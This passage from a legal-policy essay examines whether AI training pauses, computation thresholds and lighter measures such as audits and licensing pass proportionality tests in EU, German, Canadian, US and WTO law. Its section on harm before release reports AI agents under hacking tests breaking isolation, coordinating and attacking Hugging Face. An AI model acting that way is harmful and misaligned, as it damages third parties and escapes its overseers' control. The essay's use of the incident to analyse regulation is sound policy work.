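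MIRI's author does not fully trust either figure and expects about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The caution makes sense because some of the lines are based on only a few models, and one implies a fall of about 30,000-fold a year. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers trained them with the tests in mind. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

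A simpler comparison by MIRI gives some support to the faster estimates. Of two Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart, the later one performed better, although its developer used roughly a tenth as much computation to train it.

#### What this does to a threshold

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today and that number falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years the ability takes 10²⁶/*rᵗ* operations, which equals 10²⁵ when *t* = 1/log₁₀ *r*.

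| Yearly fall | Basis | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Illustration | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year |
| 20-fold | MIRI, overall expectation | 9 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, higher measured result | 7 months |

A law that fixed its threshold at 10²⁵ operations would therefore keep this ability out of reach for about two years at the slowest rate in the table and seven months at the fastest. After that, a developer could legally develop it. The threshold would still block larger runs, which might produce more dangerous abilities. In Germany, though, a legislature that left the threshold unchanged for years would find it increasingly hard to rely on its original forecast, particularly as researchers had warned about the problem since 2023.

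A regulator could instead lower the threshold every year. At a 3-fold rate, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two to keep covering the same ability. The regulator would also have to set each year's threshold at the figure it expects for the end of that year, or developers could reach that ability below the threshold before the next adjustment. Across Epoch AI's interval, the right figure after one year could be anywhere from 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²³.

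Each reduction in the threshold also subjects more developers to the restriction. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A similar training run would fall below the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's threshold today but above it after one 3-fold reduction. Lowering the threshold keeps it suitable for longer, but the growing burden counts against it at the necessity and balancing stages.

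The ban bill provides for yearly adjustment of its threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise the threshold, which is sensible if the aim is to regulate only the few most advanced developers but does not help to control a particular ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that lawmakers provide for replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

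Neither problem makes a computation threshold arbitrary. The Bundesverfassungsgericht let parliament tie the pandemic restrictions to a single number, a seven-day infection rate of 100, partly because the rate gave early warning and was easy for the public to understand. Computation also gives early warning, since a developer can estimate it before training begins.

A cap might even slow the progress that erodes it. Epoch AI attributes much of the measured progress to better data, some of which comes from larger models, and to a few innovations that save more computation as training runs grow. If the law stopped the largest runs, developers might gain less from both. But the evidence that these savings grow with scale is thin, because it comes largely from one paper's small experiments, extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger.

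### Delay as the aim

The government can defend a pause as only a way to gain time, while conceding that it will not keep a dangerous ability away forever. German law leaves room for this argument. In the pandemic case, parliament wanted to slow the spread of the virus so that hospitals could cope, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted that aim as a step towards protecting life and health.

A court would probably accept delay as the aim of an AI pause if the legislature said what the time was for and could reasonably expect the pause to provide enough of it. The ban bill states a purpose, which is to give a new department time to write safety rules. Whether the pause could be expected to last long enough depends on the figures above. If the department needed two years to write the rules, but systems below the threshold gained the dangerous ability after one, the public would be unprotected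 for the second year. The pause would still be suitable because it delayed the danger, but at the balancing stage the government would have to explain why a delay that ended too early justified the restriction.

AISI makes a related argument about hacking. It describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. This argument supports staged release more than it supports a training pause, because a company that gives defenders a new model first gives them a head start, while a pause gives them no new model to work with.

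### A step towards an agreement

A national measure may also be worth taking because it makes an international agreement more likely. The closest authority is the Bundesverfassungsgericht's order on Germany's Federal Climate Change Act. Germany produces about 2 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and cannot stop climate change alone, but the court held that Germany must still act and may not excuse itself by pointing to emissions elsewhere. The court reasoned that national measures build trust that others will do their part, and that inaction would give other states an incentive to undermine cooperation.

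The court was explaining a constitutional duty to protect the climate, not applying the suitability test to a restriction. Its reasoning carries over to some extent, because if a small national contribution is worth requiring, it should also count as a contribution under that test. But emissions add up, so every tonne Germany avoids reduces warming slightly whatever other countries do, whereas preventing a training run in Germany may make no difference if a company elsewhere builds the same system a month later. Germany's climate policy also operates under the Paris Agreement, and no comparable treaty limits AI development.

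A court would have good reason to ask what the government is doing to get an agreement with other countries. The argument that a national pause could influence other governments is strongest if the country has many of the leading developers, because others would notice its restraint, and if the law ties the pause to negotiations or to similar steps by others. A German court might accept the argument even from a small country with no negotiations under way, since a possibility of success is enough. Under the WTO's standard, that country would need evidence that its example was likely to influence other governments.

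## Can gaps in a frontier AI rule make it unlawful?

In EU law, a restriction that does some good can still fail the suitability stage if the legislature leaves similar activity unrestricted. The European Court of Justice treats a restriction as suitable only if it pursues its aim "in a consistent and systematic manner". Frontier AI laws all have gaps, because they cover only developers above a computation or money threshold, and some also exempt certain kinds of work. A company that had to stop training could therefore challenge the law as inconsistent if a rival was allowed to continue.

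The Court developed this consistency requirement mainly in cases about national laws that restrict business between member states, so it would apply most clearly if one member state licensed or paused AI training on its own. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, treat consistency as part of suitability for the EU's own measures too. Several of them work at the European AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

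### Bookmakers and casinos

Piergiorgio Gambelli and 137 others ran agencies in Italy that passed customers' bets over the internet to a licensed bookmaker in Liverpool. Italy prosecuted them because its law reserved betting to the state and its licensees. The authorities said they wanted to prevent fraud and reduce gambling, but they were also expanding the domestic betting market to raise revenue. In *Gambelli* (2003), the European Court of Justice held that a state that encourages betting to raise public revenue cannot justify such a restriction by the need to reduce betting. It left the Italian court to decide whether the law served its aims.

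The European Court of Justice viewed the Italian rules more favourably in *Placanica* (2007). Italy's highest ordinary court had concluded that their true aim was to fight crime by drawing players away from illegal operators, who accounted for half the sector's turnover according to a Senate inquiry. Legal betting must be attractive to draw those players, so the Court accepted that a controlled expansion might be consistent with this aim, although it contradicted the aim of reducing gambling. In *Ladbrokes v Sporttotalisator* (2010), the Court likewise accepted that a sole licence holder could, within limits, offer and advertise new games under a law meant to curb addiction and fraud.

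*Carmen Media* (2010) concerned a Gibraltar company that wanted to offer online sports betting in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. The state had a public monopoly on sports betting and lotteries, which it defended as a way to combat addiction, but private companies could take bets on horses and run gaming machines. The European Court of Justice accepted that difference in itself, because games vary in their stakes, speed and effect on players. But the number of German casinos had risen from 66 to 81 in six years, and the authorities had relaxed the rules on gaming machines, even though both carried a higher risk of addiction than sports betting. A German court could reasonably conclude from this that the monopoly no longer served its aim. Germany could not excuse the contradiction by saying that its federal and regional governments regulated different games.

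A government that paused private AI training for safety reasons while funding a national model of the same size would closely resemble Italy in *Gambelli*. But if it aimed to move dangerous training into a few supervised laboratories, the national model could be consistent with that aim.

### Dentists

Hartlauer, a German company, wanted to open dental clinics in Vienna and Wels. Austrian law required permission, and the authorities refused it because they thought the areas already had enough dental care. Dentists who formed a group practice needed no such permission, however large the practice. In *Hartlauer Handelsgesellschaft mbH v Wiener Landesregierung* (2009), the European Court of Justice found that group practices generally offered the same treatment as clinics, could have as many dentists, and often looked the same to patients. Austria feared that new clinics would drive out the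 dentists who worked under contract for the health insurers and would raise public spending, but it could not explain why group practices would not do the same, so the Court held the permission requirement unlawful.

The Court also held that a licensing authority needs objective criteria that applicants know in advance, which the Austrian authorities lacked. Vienna judged need by the number of patients per dentist but had not told applicants what number it would apply. Upper Austria asked local dentists about waiting times, although they would compete with the new clinic. An AI licensing authority would have the same problem if it rejected models as unsafe without a published standard, or on the advice of rival developers.

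Domnica Petersen, a dentist in Germany, lost her right to treat patients under the public health insurance system because she had turned 68. That system covers 90 per cent of the population. The age limit had exceptions. Older dentists could still work where there was a shortage, or stand in for a colleague who was ill or away. Some who had joined the system late could stay until they had completed 20 years. The limit did not apply to private practice.

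In *Domnica Petersen v Berufungsausschuss für Zahnärzte für den Bezirk Westfalen-Lippe* (2010), the European Court of Justice accepted several exceptions to Germany's age limit for dentists. Those for shortages and absences kept treatment available, and the one for late starters covered a small group for a limited time. Whether the exception for private practice made the age limit unlawful depended on the limit's aim. If Germany wanted to protect patients from dentists whose skills had declined, the age limit was not necessary for health, because the exception left private patients unprotected indefinitely. If it wanted to control public spending, the exception did no harm, because private dentists were irrelevant to that aim. The Court left the German court to determine the actual aim.

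A court could examine a gap in an AI law in the same way. It would ask whether the activity the law leaves out carries a similar risk, as Austria's group practices did, and whether the omission defeats the aim or only makes the law somewhat less effective. It would also look for a reason for the gap, because a good one can justify an exception even when the risks are similar, as it did for the late-starting dentists. These judgments all depend on the law's aim, so the legislature should state it. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to state the outcome they want and use it to guide their choice of threshold. That is sound policy advice, and in Europe it would also spare judges from having to infer the aim.

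### What the AI laws leave out

A European legislature might copy terms from the American laws. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both start at 10²⁶ operations and reserve their heavier duties for larger companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has closely followed California's thresholds since it was amended in 2026. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, whatever its developer earns. The table describes the FRONTIER Act as introduced, based on the summary by Rep. Trahan's office.

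| Possible gap | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer above the computation threshold with little revenue | Full duties for models with systemic risk | Report on each new model and incident reports, but no safety framework | As in SB 53, and no audit; emergency orders still apply |
| Model used only inside the company | Largely outside the Act, though a recital suggests otherwise | Large developers must assess the risk | Large developers must report the risk; emergency orders can stop the use |
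| Government and defence | Exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Harm from lawful federal activity does not count as catastrophic risk | As in SB 53 |
| Research | Exempts models made solely for scientific research | No general exemption | No general exemption |

Leaving out internal use is a more serious gap for some aims than for others. Outsiders cannot easily misuse a model that only its developer's staff can reach, though they might steal it. A law meant to stop criminals from getting help with a weapon is therefore only slightly less effective if it applies only from release. The gap matters much more if the law is meant to keep models under their developers' control, because staff will run the model before release, perhaps giving it access to the company's own computers. A pause on releases alone would have this gap, but a pause on training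 would stop the model before anyone could use it.

A military laboratory runs much the same risk of an accident as a company training a model of the same size. The EU has a good reason for its defence exemption, since the Treaties leave national security to the member states. A member state that paused training at home would need a different reason to exempt its armed forces. Their secure buildings and chain of command are an argument for separate military safety rules. Without such rules, the exemption would look a lot like the one for private dentists.

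Research exemptions are easier to defend when they are narrow, because an exemption for anyone who called their work research could cover most of the industry. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited universities only for their academic research.

Before New York's governor signed that bill, the law professor Martin Ebers criticized a different gap. He objected in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze* that the bill put every duty on developers and none on the companies that fine-tune or deploy their models, even though these companies can disable safeguards or add new abilities. This gap matters most for open-weight models, because a developer that offers fine-tuning only through its own service can monitor customers and refuse some requests, but loses that control once it publishes the weights. Ebers concludes that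 lawmakers should cover everyone involved or wait until they understand the risks better. The gap supports wider coverage more than waiting, because only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it.

Every computation threshold also leaves out models just below it, and this gap becomes more serious as algorithms improve. The EU AI Act partly remedies this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable, so a rival's equally dangerous model may still be covered. The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions a power to raise its thresholds but none to lower them, so its gaps could grow but not shrink without a new law.

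### Two equally capable models

Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the models score equally on tests of whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. One company has $2 billion in annual revenue and spends heavily on AI. The other is a start-up with $30 million in annual revenue that has spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI over three years. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the first is a "large" developer, because the start-up exceeds the spending threshold but not the revenue threshold. The start-up needs no safety framework or yearly audit as a result.

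Revenue is a poor measure of how many people could misuse a model, because a start-up that gives its weights away may have millions of users and hardly any sales. Revenue also has little to do with whether someone steals the model or its developer loses control of it. A young company may even be more vulnerable if it has fewer security staff.

Compliance costs justify many exemptions for small businesses, but they do not explain this one very well. As a rough illustration, assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The training run would then take about 139 million chip-hours and cost roughly $280 million. A $2 million audit would add less than 1 per cent to that. Mougan and colleagues do think regulators should weigh a burden relative to a provider's size and capacity. They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones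 if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. That would support a lighter duty for the start-up at first, but it would hardly support exempting it altogether.

The legislature might also want to limit the regulator's workload, since an office that can supervise five companies well may struggle with fifty. That is a respectable reason, but probably a weak one here, because few companies can pay for a training run of this size.

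The revenue threshold therefore leaves out this start-up without a convincing reason based on risk or administration. If a member state copied the audit rule, it would probably still survive a legal challenge, because few companies get this far without revenue, the start-up still has some duties, and the law covers most of the models it is meant to cover. A pause with the same exemption would be much harder to defend, because the start-up could lawfully do what the pause was meant to prevent, and engineers and investors would have good reason to join it. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together, which makes it harder for a large company to use a subsidiary to get the exemption, but this would not stop investors from backing an independent company.

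### One step at a time

A legislature can defend a gap by arguing that it is regulating in stages. In *Arcelor* (2008), a steel company complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel but not chemicals or aluminium. The European Court of Justice, applying the related principle of equal treatment, allowed the legislature to introduce a new and complex scheme step by step if it chose the first industries on objective criteria and reviewed the choice at reasonable intervals. The chemical industry had about 34,000 installations, and adding them to a scheme that covered about 10,000 would have made it much harder to run. Aluminium producers directly emitted far less carbon dioxide than steelmakers.

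A legislature also doesn't have to ban old dangers before it bans a new one. In 2004, the Court upheld an EU ban on snus, a tobacco that users place under the lip, although cigarettes and chewing tobacco remained legal. One reason was that snus was new to the markets where the ban applied. A legislature could use similar reasoning to defend a pause on new AI models that left existing ones on sale.

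But the step-by-step defence is weaker for a rule that exempts a handful of well-funded start-ups than for one that exempts 34,000 chemical plants. It also weakens as the regulator gains experience without taking the promised second step. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state agency to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The defence doesn't help a legislature that is moving in the opposite direction, as Germany was when it let casinos multiply.

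A developer that wins its challenge might gain only temporary relief. A national court must refuse to apply a national rule that conflicts with EU law, as the European Court of Justice confirmed in *Petersen*, and it may not keep the rule in force while parliament closes the gap. The developer could therefore resume training at once. But parliament could then pass a new pause that included the start-up, and the developer would have to stop again.

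In the United States, a gap in a law can be evidence that its stated aim is not the real one. The city of Hialeah in Florida banned ritual animal sacrifice to protect public health and animals, but let people kill animals for many other reasons. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), the Supreme Court concluded that the city was targeting a religion. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court doubted California's reasons for restricting the sale of violent video games to minors because the state had left other violent entertainment alone. American lawyers call such laws under-inclusive. Under-inclusiveness alone does not make a law invalid, and in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) the Court repeated that a state need not address every part of a problem at once. When a law regulates only business and affects no specially protected right,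 judges accept almost any plausible reason for a gap. A developer would have a better chance of defeating a law that restricted what it could publish but let a competitor publish the same thing.

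## When does a lighter measure make a heavier one unnecessary?

Even a pause that applies to everyone it should can be unlawful if a lighter measure would have achieved the same aim. Courts examine this at the necessity stage, where a developer would cite audits, licensing or limits on deployment as lighter alternatives.

A pause fails the necessity stage if the lawmaker could have adopted an alternative that achieves the aim at least as well and imposes a smaller burden. An alternative that achieves the aim even slightly less well does not make the pause unnecessary, however light its burden.

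The invented figures below show how few measures the rule eliminates.

| Measure | Danger removed | Burden (pause = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | 20% | 5 |
| Audits, with a power to stop training | 60% | 25 |
| Deployment restriction | 50% | 40 |
| Licensing | 85% | 60 |
| Pause | 90% | 100 |

Audits remove more danger than the deployment restriction at a lower burden, so the deployment restriction is unnecessary. Every other measure passes the test because no lighter measure removes as much danger. The pause removes only five percentage points more danger than licensing, but it would pass even if its burden were ten times as high. Real burdens fall on different people, and nobody can measure the danger this precisely, but better figures would not change how the test works.

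### How different courts put the rule

The main versions differ in how well the alternative has to work and how much lighter it has to be.

| Law | How well the alternative must work | How much lighter it must be | Who has to persuade the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Appropriate for the aim; in practice, usually as well as the measure | Less onerous | The challenger, for EU legislation; the state, for national limits on trade |
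| Germany | Clearly as well, in every respect | Lighter for the person restricted and no heavier for anyone else | No formal burden of proof, but doubt counts against the alternative |
| Canada | Well enough to serve the aim in a real and substantial way | Less harmful to the right | The government |
| WTO general exceptions | Well enough to reach the chosen level of protection | Less restrictive of trade | The complaining country names an alternative; the defending country rebuts it |
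| WTO agreement on health measures, Article 5.6 | Well enough to reach the chosen level of protection | Significantly less restrictive of trade | The complaining country |

Under the *Fedesa* rule, a legislature must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures. Read literally, this would help a developer, since audits could be appropriate without being as effective as a pause, but the Court of Justice did not apply the rule that way to the hormone ban. The challengers argued that labels and consumer information would be enough. The Court held that the Council, the body of national ministers that had adopted the ban, was entitled to disagree, because the ban also aimed to remove trade barriers and unequal competition between member states. The Council had also said, without contradiction, that allowing some hormones would require expensive controls that might not work. A legislature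 defending an AI pause could make a similar argument against relying on published safety plans and licensing.

Germany's version of the test is the hardest for a challenger to meet. As the Bundesverfassungsgericht repeated in its pandemic decision, it must be clear that the alternative is equally effective in every respect. It must also not place a greater burden on third parties or the general public. A developer could suggest that, instead of imposing a pause, the state should build a laboratory to test every large model. That would burden the developer much less, but a German court could refuse to count it as a milder measure because taxpayers would have to pay for it.

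The Supreme Court of Canada calls this stage minimal impairment. In *Oakes* (1986), it said that a law should impair a right "as little as possible", but it later accepted any law within a range of reasonable alternatives. Even so, in *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), the Court struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising after the government failed to show that a partial ban would be less effective. The government had studied the alternatives but refused to disclose the results.

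The Canadian court came closest to rejecting strict equality in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). Members of a religious community objected to being photographed for driving licences. The Court said it should not take the demand for an equally effective alternative to an impractical extreme, and would consider any alternative that protected the government's goal sufficiently. The community lost because licences without photographs would have seriously weakened the province's defence against identity fraud. In Canada, a developer could therefore argue that AI licensing is good enough even if a pause is slightly better.

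#### Measuring against a chosen level

Under WTO law, the alternative has to achieve the level of protection the government has chosen, *L*, that is, *E(A)* ≥ *L*. This level may be lower than what the government's own measure achieves. Suppose the legislature in the invented example had decided to remove at least 80 per cent of the danger. Licensing would reach that level with a lighter burden, so the pause would be unnecessary even though it would remove more danger.

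This matters most when a legislature has clearly stated its level of protection. In *Australia – Salmon* (1998), a dispute over an import ban on fresh salmon, the WTO Appellate Body held that panels may infer an unstated or vague level from the measure itself. The inferred level will tend to match what the measure achieves, which makes the comparison as strict as the German one. A legislature that wants to protect its pause from challenge therefore has a reason to say little about how much risk it tolerates, even though everyone else would benefit from knowing.

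A footnote to Article 5.6 of the WTO's agreement on health measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, also requires the alternative to be "significantly less restrictive to trade". So a government does not have to defend every detail of a measure against a marginally lighter version. By analogy, a developer could not defeat a six-month pause by proposing one of five months and three weeks.

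### Who names the alternative?

WTO law does not require a legislature to show that it considered every conceivable alternative, which would be impossible. The leading case, *US – Gambling* (2005), began when Antigua, a Caribbean country that licensed online casinos, challenged three American federal laws against remote gambling. The United States defended the laws as a way to prevent money laundering, fraud and underage gambling.

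The WTO Appellate Body held that a government defending a measure must first present evidence and arguments that the measure is necessary. Showing that it makes some contribution to its goal is not enough, but the government doesn't have to list the alternatives and rule them out. If the complaining country then names an alternative, the government must explain why its own measure is still necessary, for example because the alternative would not reach the desired level of protection. An alternative is not "reasonably available" if it exists only in theory, if the government cannot adopt it, or if it would involve prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties.

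A legislature could argue on this basis that it cannot test every large model because it has no staff who know how. That argument is fair in the first year of a pause but poor in the fifth if the government has not tried to hire anyone.

In *US – Gambling*, the panel ruled against the United States because it had refused to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed this finding, holding that consultations are a process with an uncertain result and so cannot be compared with an existing ban. The same objection would defeat a developer that proposed talks between government and industry, or more research on evaluations, as an alternative to a pause. The developer would have to propose a definite measure, such as an audit before each training run by an auditor who can stop the run.

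The complaining country must also argue for the lighter measure itself. In *Japan – Agricultural Products* (1999), the United States challenged Japan's rule that exporters must test their pest treatments separately for each variety of fruit. Scientists advising the panel suggested a lighter method, and the panel relied on it to find that Japan had breached Article 5.6. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the United States had never argued for that method. The panel could use its experts to help it understand the arguments, but not to make the United States' case for it.

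EU law requires a member state that restricts trade to justify the restriction, so the state would bear more of the burden of proof than a challenger to an EU regulation. But in *Commission v Italy* (2009), a case about motorcycle trailers, the Court of Justice said a state does not have to prove that no other conceivable measure could achieve the same result.

These rules suit AI reasonably well. A frontier developer knows more than any legislature about what would make its training safer, so it should have to propose a specific measure. Once it has, it should not also have to prove how a public authority would perform, because the authority knows its own budget, staff and powers.

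### How equal is equally effective?

Under strict equality, a lighter measure counts as an alternative only if it prevents at least as much harm as the heavier one. A complete stop nearly always prevents a little more harm than a rule with conditions, since someone may break the conditions or an inspector may miss something. Almost every heavy measure would therefore pass the necessity stage, failing only if the lawmaker had overlooked a lighter measure that was at least as effective.

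Allowing a margin seems to be the remedy. In the invented example, licensing would make the pause unnecessary if the court ignored differences of up to five percentage points. But to choose that figure, the court would have to decide how much extra danger people should accept for a lighter burden, which is the question the balancing stage is supposed to answer.

The legal philosopher David Bilchitz sets out this problem in *Necessity and Proportionality* (2014) and proposes a middle course. A court would identify the possible alternatives and ask whether each achieves the aim "in a real and substantial manner", even if not to the same extent. It would then assess how each affects the right and decide whether one is preferable overall. Bilchitz accepts that this brings some balancing into the necessity stage. The Supreme Court of India drew on his approach in its 2018 judgment on Aadhaar,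 the national biometric identity system.

Eva Brems and Laurens Lavrysen found in a 2015 article that the European Court of Human Rights does not systematically examine less restrictive means, and argued that it should do so more consistently. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the Court upheld a ban on political advertising on television and radio. It said that the central question was whether parliament had stayed within its discretion when it struck the balance, not whether it should have adopted less restrictive rules.

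In *Proportionality in modern regulatory states confused about priorities*, de Hert (2024) argues that European courts like the language of a structured test but leave themselves room when they apply it. If he is right, neither the strict nor the loose version describes very accurately what judges do. He adds that scholars tend to dismiss the many judgments that do not follow the structure as poorly reasoned. He also thinks that the courts' looseness often favours the state, so a flexible test may not produce the lighter rule a developer hopes for.

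For AI restrictions, strict equality is the better rule if the court seriously weighs benefits against burdens at the balancing stage. It separates the factual question of whether licensing works as well as a pause from the political question of how much danger to accept. If the court usually stops after necessity, strict equality is much harder to defend, because no judge then asks whether the heavier measure's small extra effectiveness justifies its greater burden.

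### Three tests of hacking ability

Regulators face the same problem on a smaller scale when they decide how much testing to demand. The European AI Office held workshops on how proportionality limits the AI Act's duty to evaluate the most advanced models for systemic risks. Mougan and colleagues report the results in *Science* and compare evaluations by effectiveness and burden.

They measure effectiveness by how much an evaluation reveals about a risk. A useful evaluation reflects real conditions, detects changes in the model's ability, tests something relevant to the harm in question and follows sound measurement practice. The burden includes the cost of designing and running the evaluation and how far it intrudes on the developer, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model. An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation reveals at least as much with a lower burden.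 The evaluations that pass this test form a Pareto frontier, along which a regulator can get more information only by imposing a greater burden.

As an example, the article takes a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three ways to test for this ability:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the parts of the code that contain planted flaws. It is cheap to set up and run. A model that fails even this is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success says little because real attackers get no such help.
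- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more kinds of task. It requires the tester to connect several systems and costs more to run.
- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the most reliable statistics. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

The necessity stage removes only versions of an evaluation that cost more than they need to for what they reveal. Each of the three methods includes evaluations for which no cheaper alternative reveals as much, so the stage does not rule out any method. The regulator has to choose between the methods by balancing, and HonestCyberEval could come first if it tests in stages.

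The article allows that a regulator could treat two evaluations as equally effective if they differ only negligibly in what they reveal, and require only the less burdensome one. But Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as negligible requires a value judgment where the evidence is incomplete. They describe the evaluations' burdens and benefits but do not measure them, and they call the example simplified.

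A pause and an audit are harder to compare than the three tests, which all produce information about one type of attack. A pause prevents some models from existing, whereas an audit looks for faults in how a company runs its safety work. The frontier is still a useful picture of the legal problem, because a very heavy measure can lie at its far end and pass the necessity stage.

### Harm before release

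A deployment restriction takes effect only at release, so it cannot prevent harm that begins while the developer is still testing a model.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents should have been isolated but had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A law on who may use a model after release would not have applied, because the attack happened during OpenAI's own testing.

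For this kind of harm, a deployment restriction is less effective than a measure that also applies inside the laboratory, and under strict equality a legislature can reject the restriction for that reason alone. But the incident does not show that a pause on training is necessary, because the company was testing agents that already existed. A pause that forbade only new training would have allowed the same test.

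As a more precise alternative, a developer could propose rules for dangerous tests that require an outside check of the isolation before each test, a limit on the number of agents, and someone on duty who can shut them down. These rules would be far less burdensome than a pause. The legislature could reply that OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents, and that a pause would at least keep more capable ones from being built. Whether a court should accept that reply depends on how it treats doubt about whether the new rules would work, but it should at least require the legislature to answer this proposal rather than the easier one about deployment.

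### Packages of lighter measures

A developer will rarely find one lighter measure that does everything a pause does, but it can propose several together, as the European Communities (the EU's name at the WTO at the time) did in *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres*. Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres, which wear out sooner than new ones. It argued that discarded tyres breed mosquitoes that carry dengue and malaria, and cause fires that are hard to control. The European Communities proposed a long list of alternatives, including landfill, recycling and burning tyres for energy.

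The panel found that these alternatives could not safely eliminate the risks "either individually or collectively", according to Julia Qin's note on the case in the NUS Centre for International Law's *WTO Unit 8 General Exceptions* (2017). A court should also consider alternatives for AI both separately and together. If it tested audits, licensing and secure testing only one at a time, each would fail for leaving some risk unaddressed, even if the others covered that risk.

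How well a package of lighter measures works depends on whether its parts fail in the same cases. Suppose an audit would stop 60 per cent of dangerous models and a licensing review would also stop 60 per cent. If each misses models independently, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of dangerous models get past both, and the package stops 84 per cent. But if the auditor and the licensing authority rely on the same evaluation, they may miss the same models, in which case the package stops only 60 per cent. A developer should therefore combine measures that fail for different reasons, such as an evaluation of the model and a secure testing site that limits the damage if the evaluation is wrong. It must also count the combined burden, since five duties that are light individually may be heavy together.

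The WTO Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the tyre ban was necessary. It distinguished the ban, which prevented waste, from measures that dealt with the waste afterwards. Some disposal methods had risks of their own, while others cost so much that they could handle only a limited number of tyres. A legislature could similarly argue that audits might not cover every model that needs one, less because of their price than because there may be too few qualified auditors.

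The Appellate Body also refused to treat some of the proposals as alternatives, which is more troubling for a developer. It reasoned that better collection of old tyres and better enforcement of a separate ban on used tyres complemented the import ban because they were parts of the same policy. A legislature that required both audits and a pause could likewise say that better audits complement the pause. Without a limit, this reasoning would let a legislature protect any ban by adopting the lighter measures alongside it. A court should instead ask how much the pause adds once the audits are in place, and compare that with what a stricter audit would add.

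Brazil won on necessity but still lost the case because of an exemption for tyres from its partners in MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc. Brazil had made the exemption because a regional tribunal ruled against the ban. The panel excused it because few tyres entered under it, but the Appellate Body held that the reason for the exemption had nothing to do with health and even worked against the ban's aim. The United States had a similar problem in *US – Gambling*, because it could not show that its laws treated foreign and domestic companies alike when they took remote bets on horse races. A country that paused AI imports but exempted an ally's models for diplomatic reasons would risk the same result, even if it let in only a few models.

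### The sequence in the EU AI Act

A legislature can also order measures from lightest to heaviest, so that an authority moves to the next only when the last has not been enough. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do roughly this for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask a developer for documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code.

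Article 93 gives the Commission its strongest powers. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

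The order is flexible. An alert from the scientists can lead straight to an evaluation, and Article 93 makes only the request to reduce a systemic risk depend on an earlier evaluation. This is sensible, because proportionality lets an authority skip a lighter step that it has good reason to think will fail, but requires it to explain why it skipped a step that would have worked.

A developer could cite this sequence as a ready-made alternative to a pause. It burdens only the companies whose models raise concern, and it ends as soon as the concern does. But it is clearly weaker than a pause against laboratory accidents, because the stops listed in Article 93 all concern a model's availability on the market, and none expressly halts a training run or an internal test.

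The sequence may also be too slow. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. An authority that began by requesting documents would have received them long after the damage. Even the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting an imminent catastrophic risk is about as long as the attack. When harm develops this quickly, an authority that steps in later cannot prevent it as well as a pause already in force, so a developer would have to offer safeguards that already operate when the test begins.

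## How can burdens on different people be compared?

An audit is easy to compare with a pause, and less restrictive, because the same developer would either pay for the audit or stop training. Licensing is harder to compare with a pause because the two measures burden different companies. A pause mainly affects a few large laboratories, whereas licensing may be hardest on companies that have never trained a large model. If replacing a pause with licensing helps one group and hurts another, a court needs a rule for deciding which measure is less restrictive.

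### Who bears the cost of each measure

A pause on training above 10²⁵ operations directly stops only the companies that can afford such runs. Their investors and suppliers also lose money, and users wait longer for better models. Smaller developers may benefit, because they can catch up while the leaders are paused.

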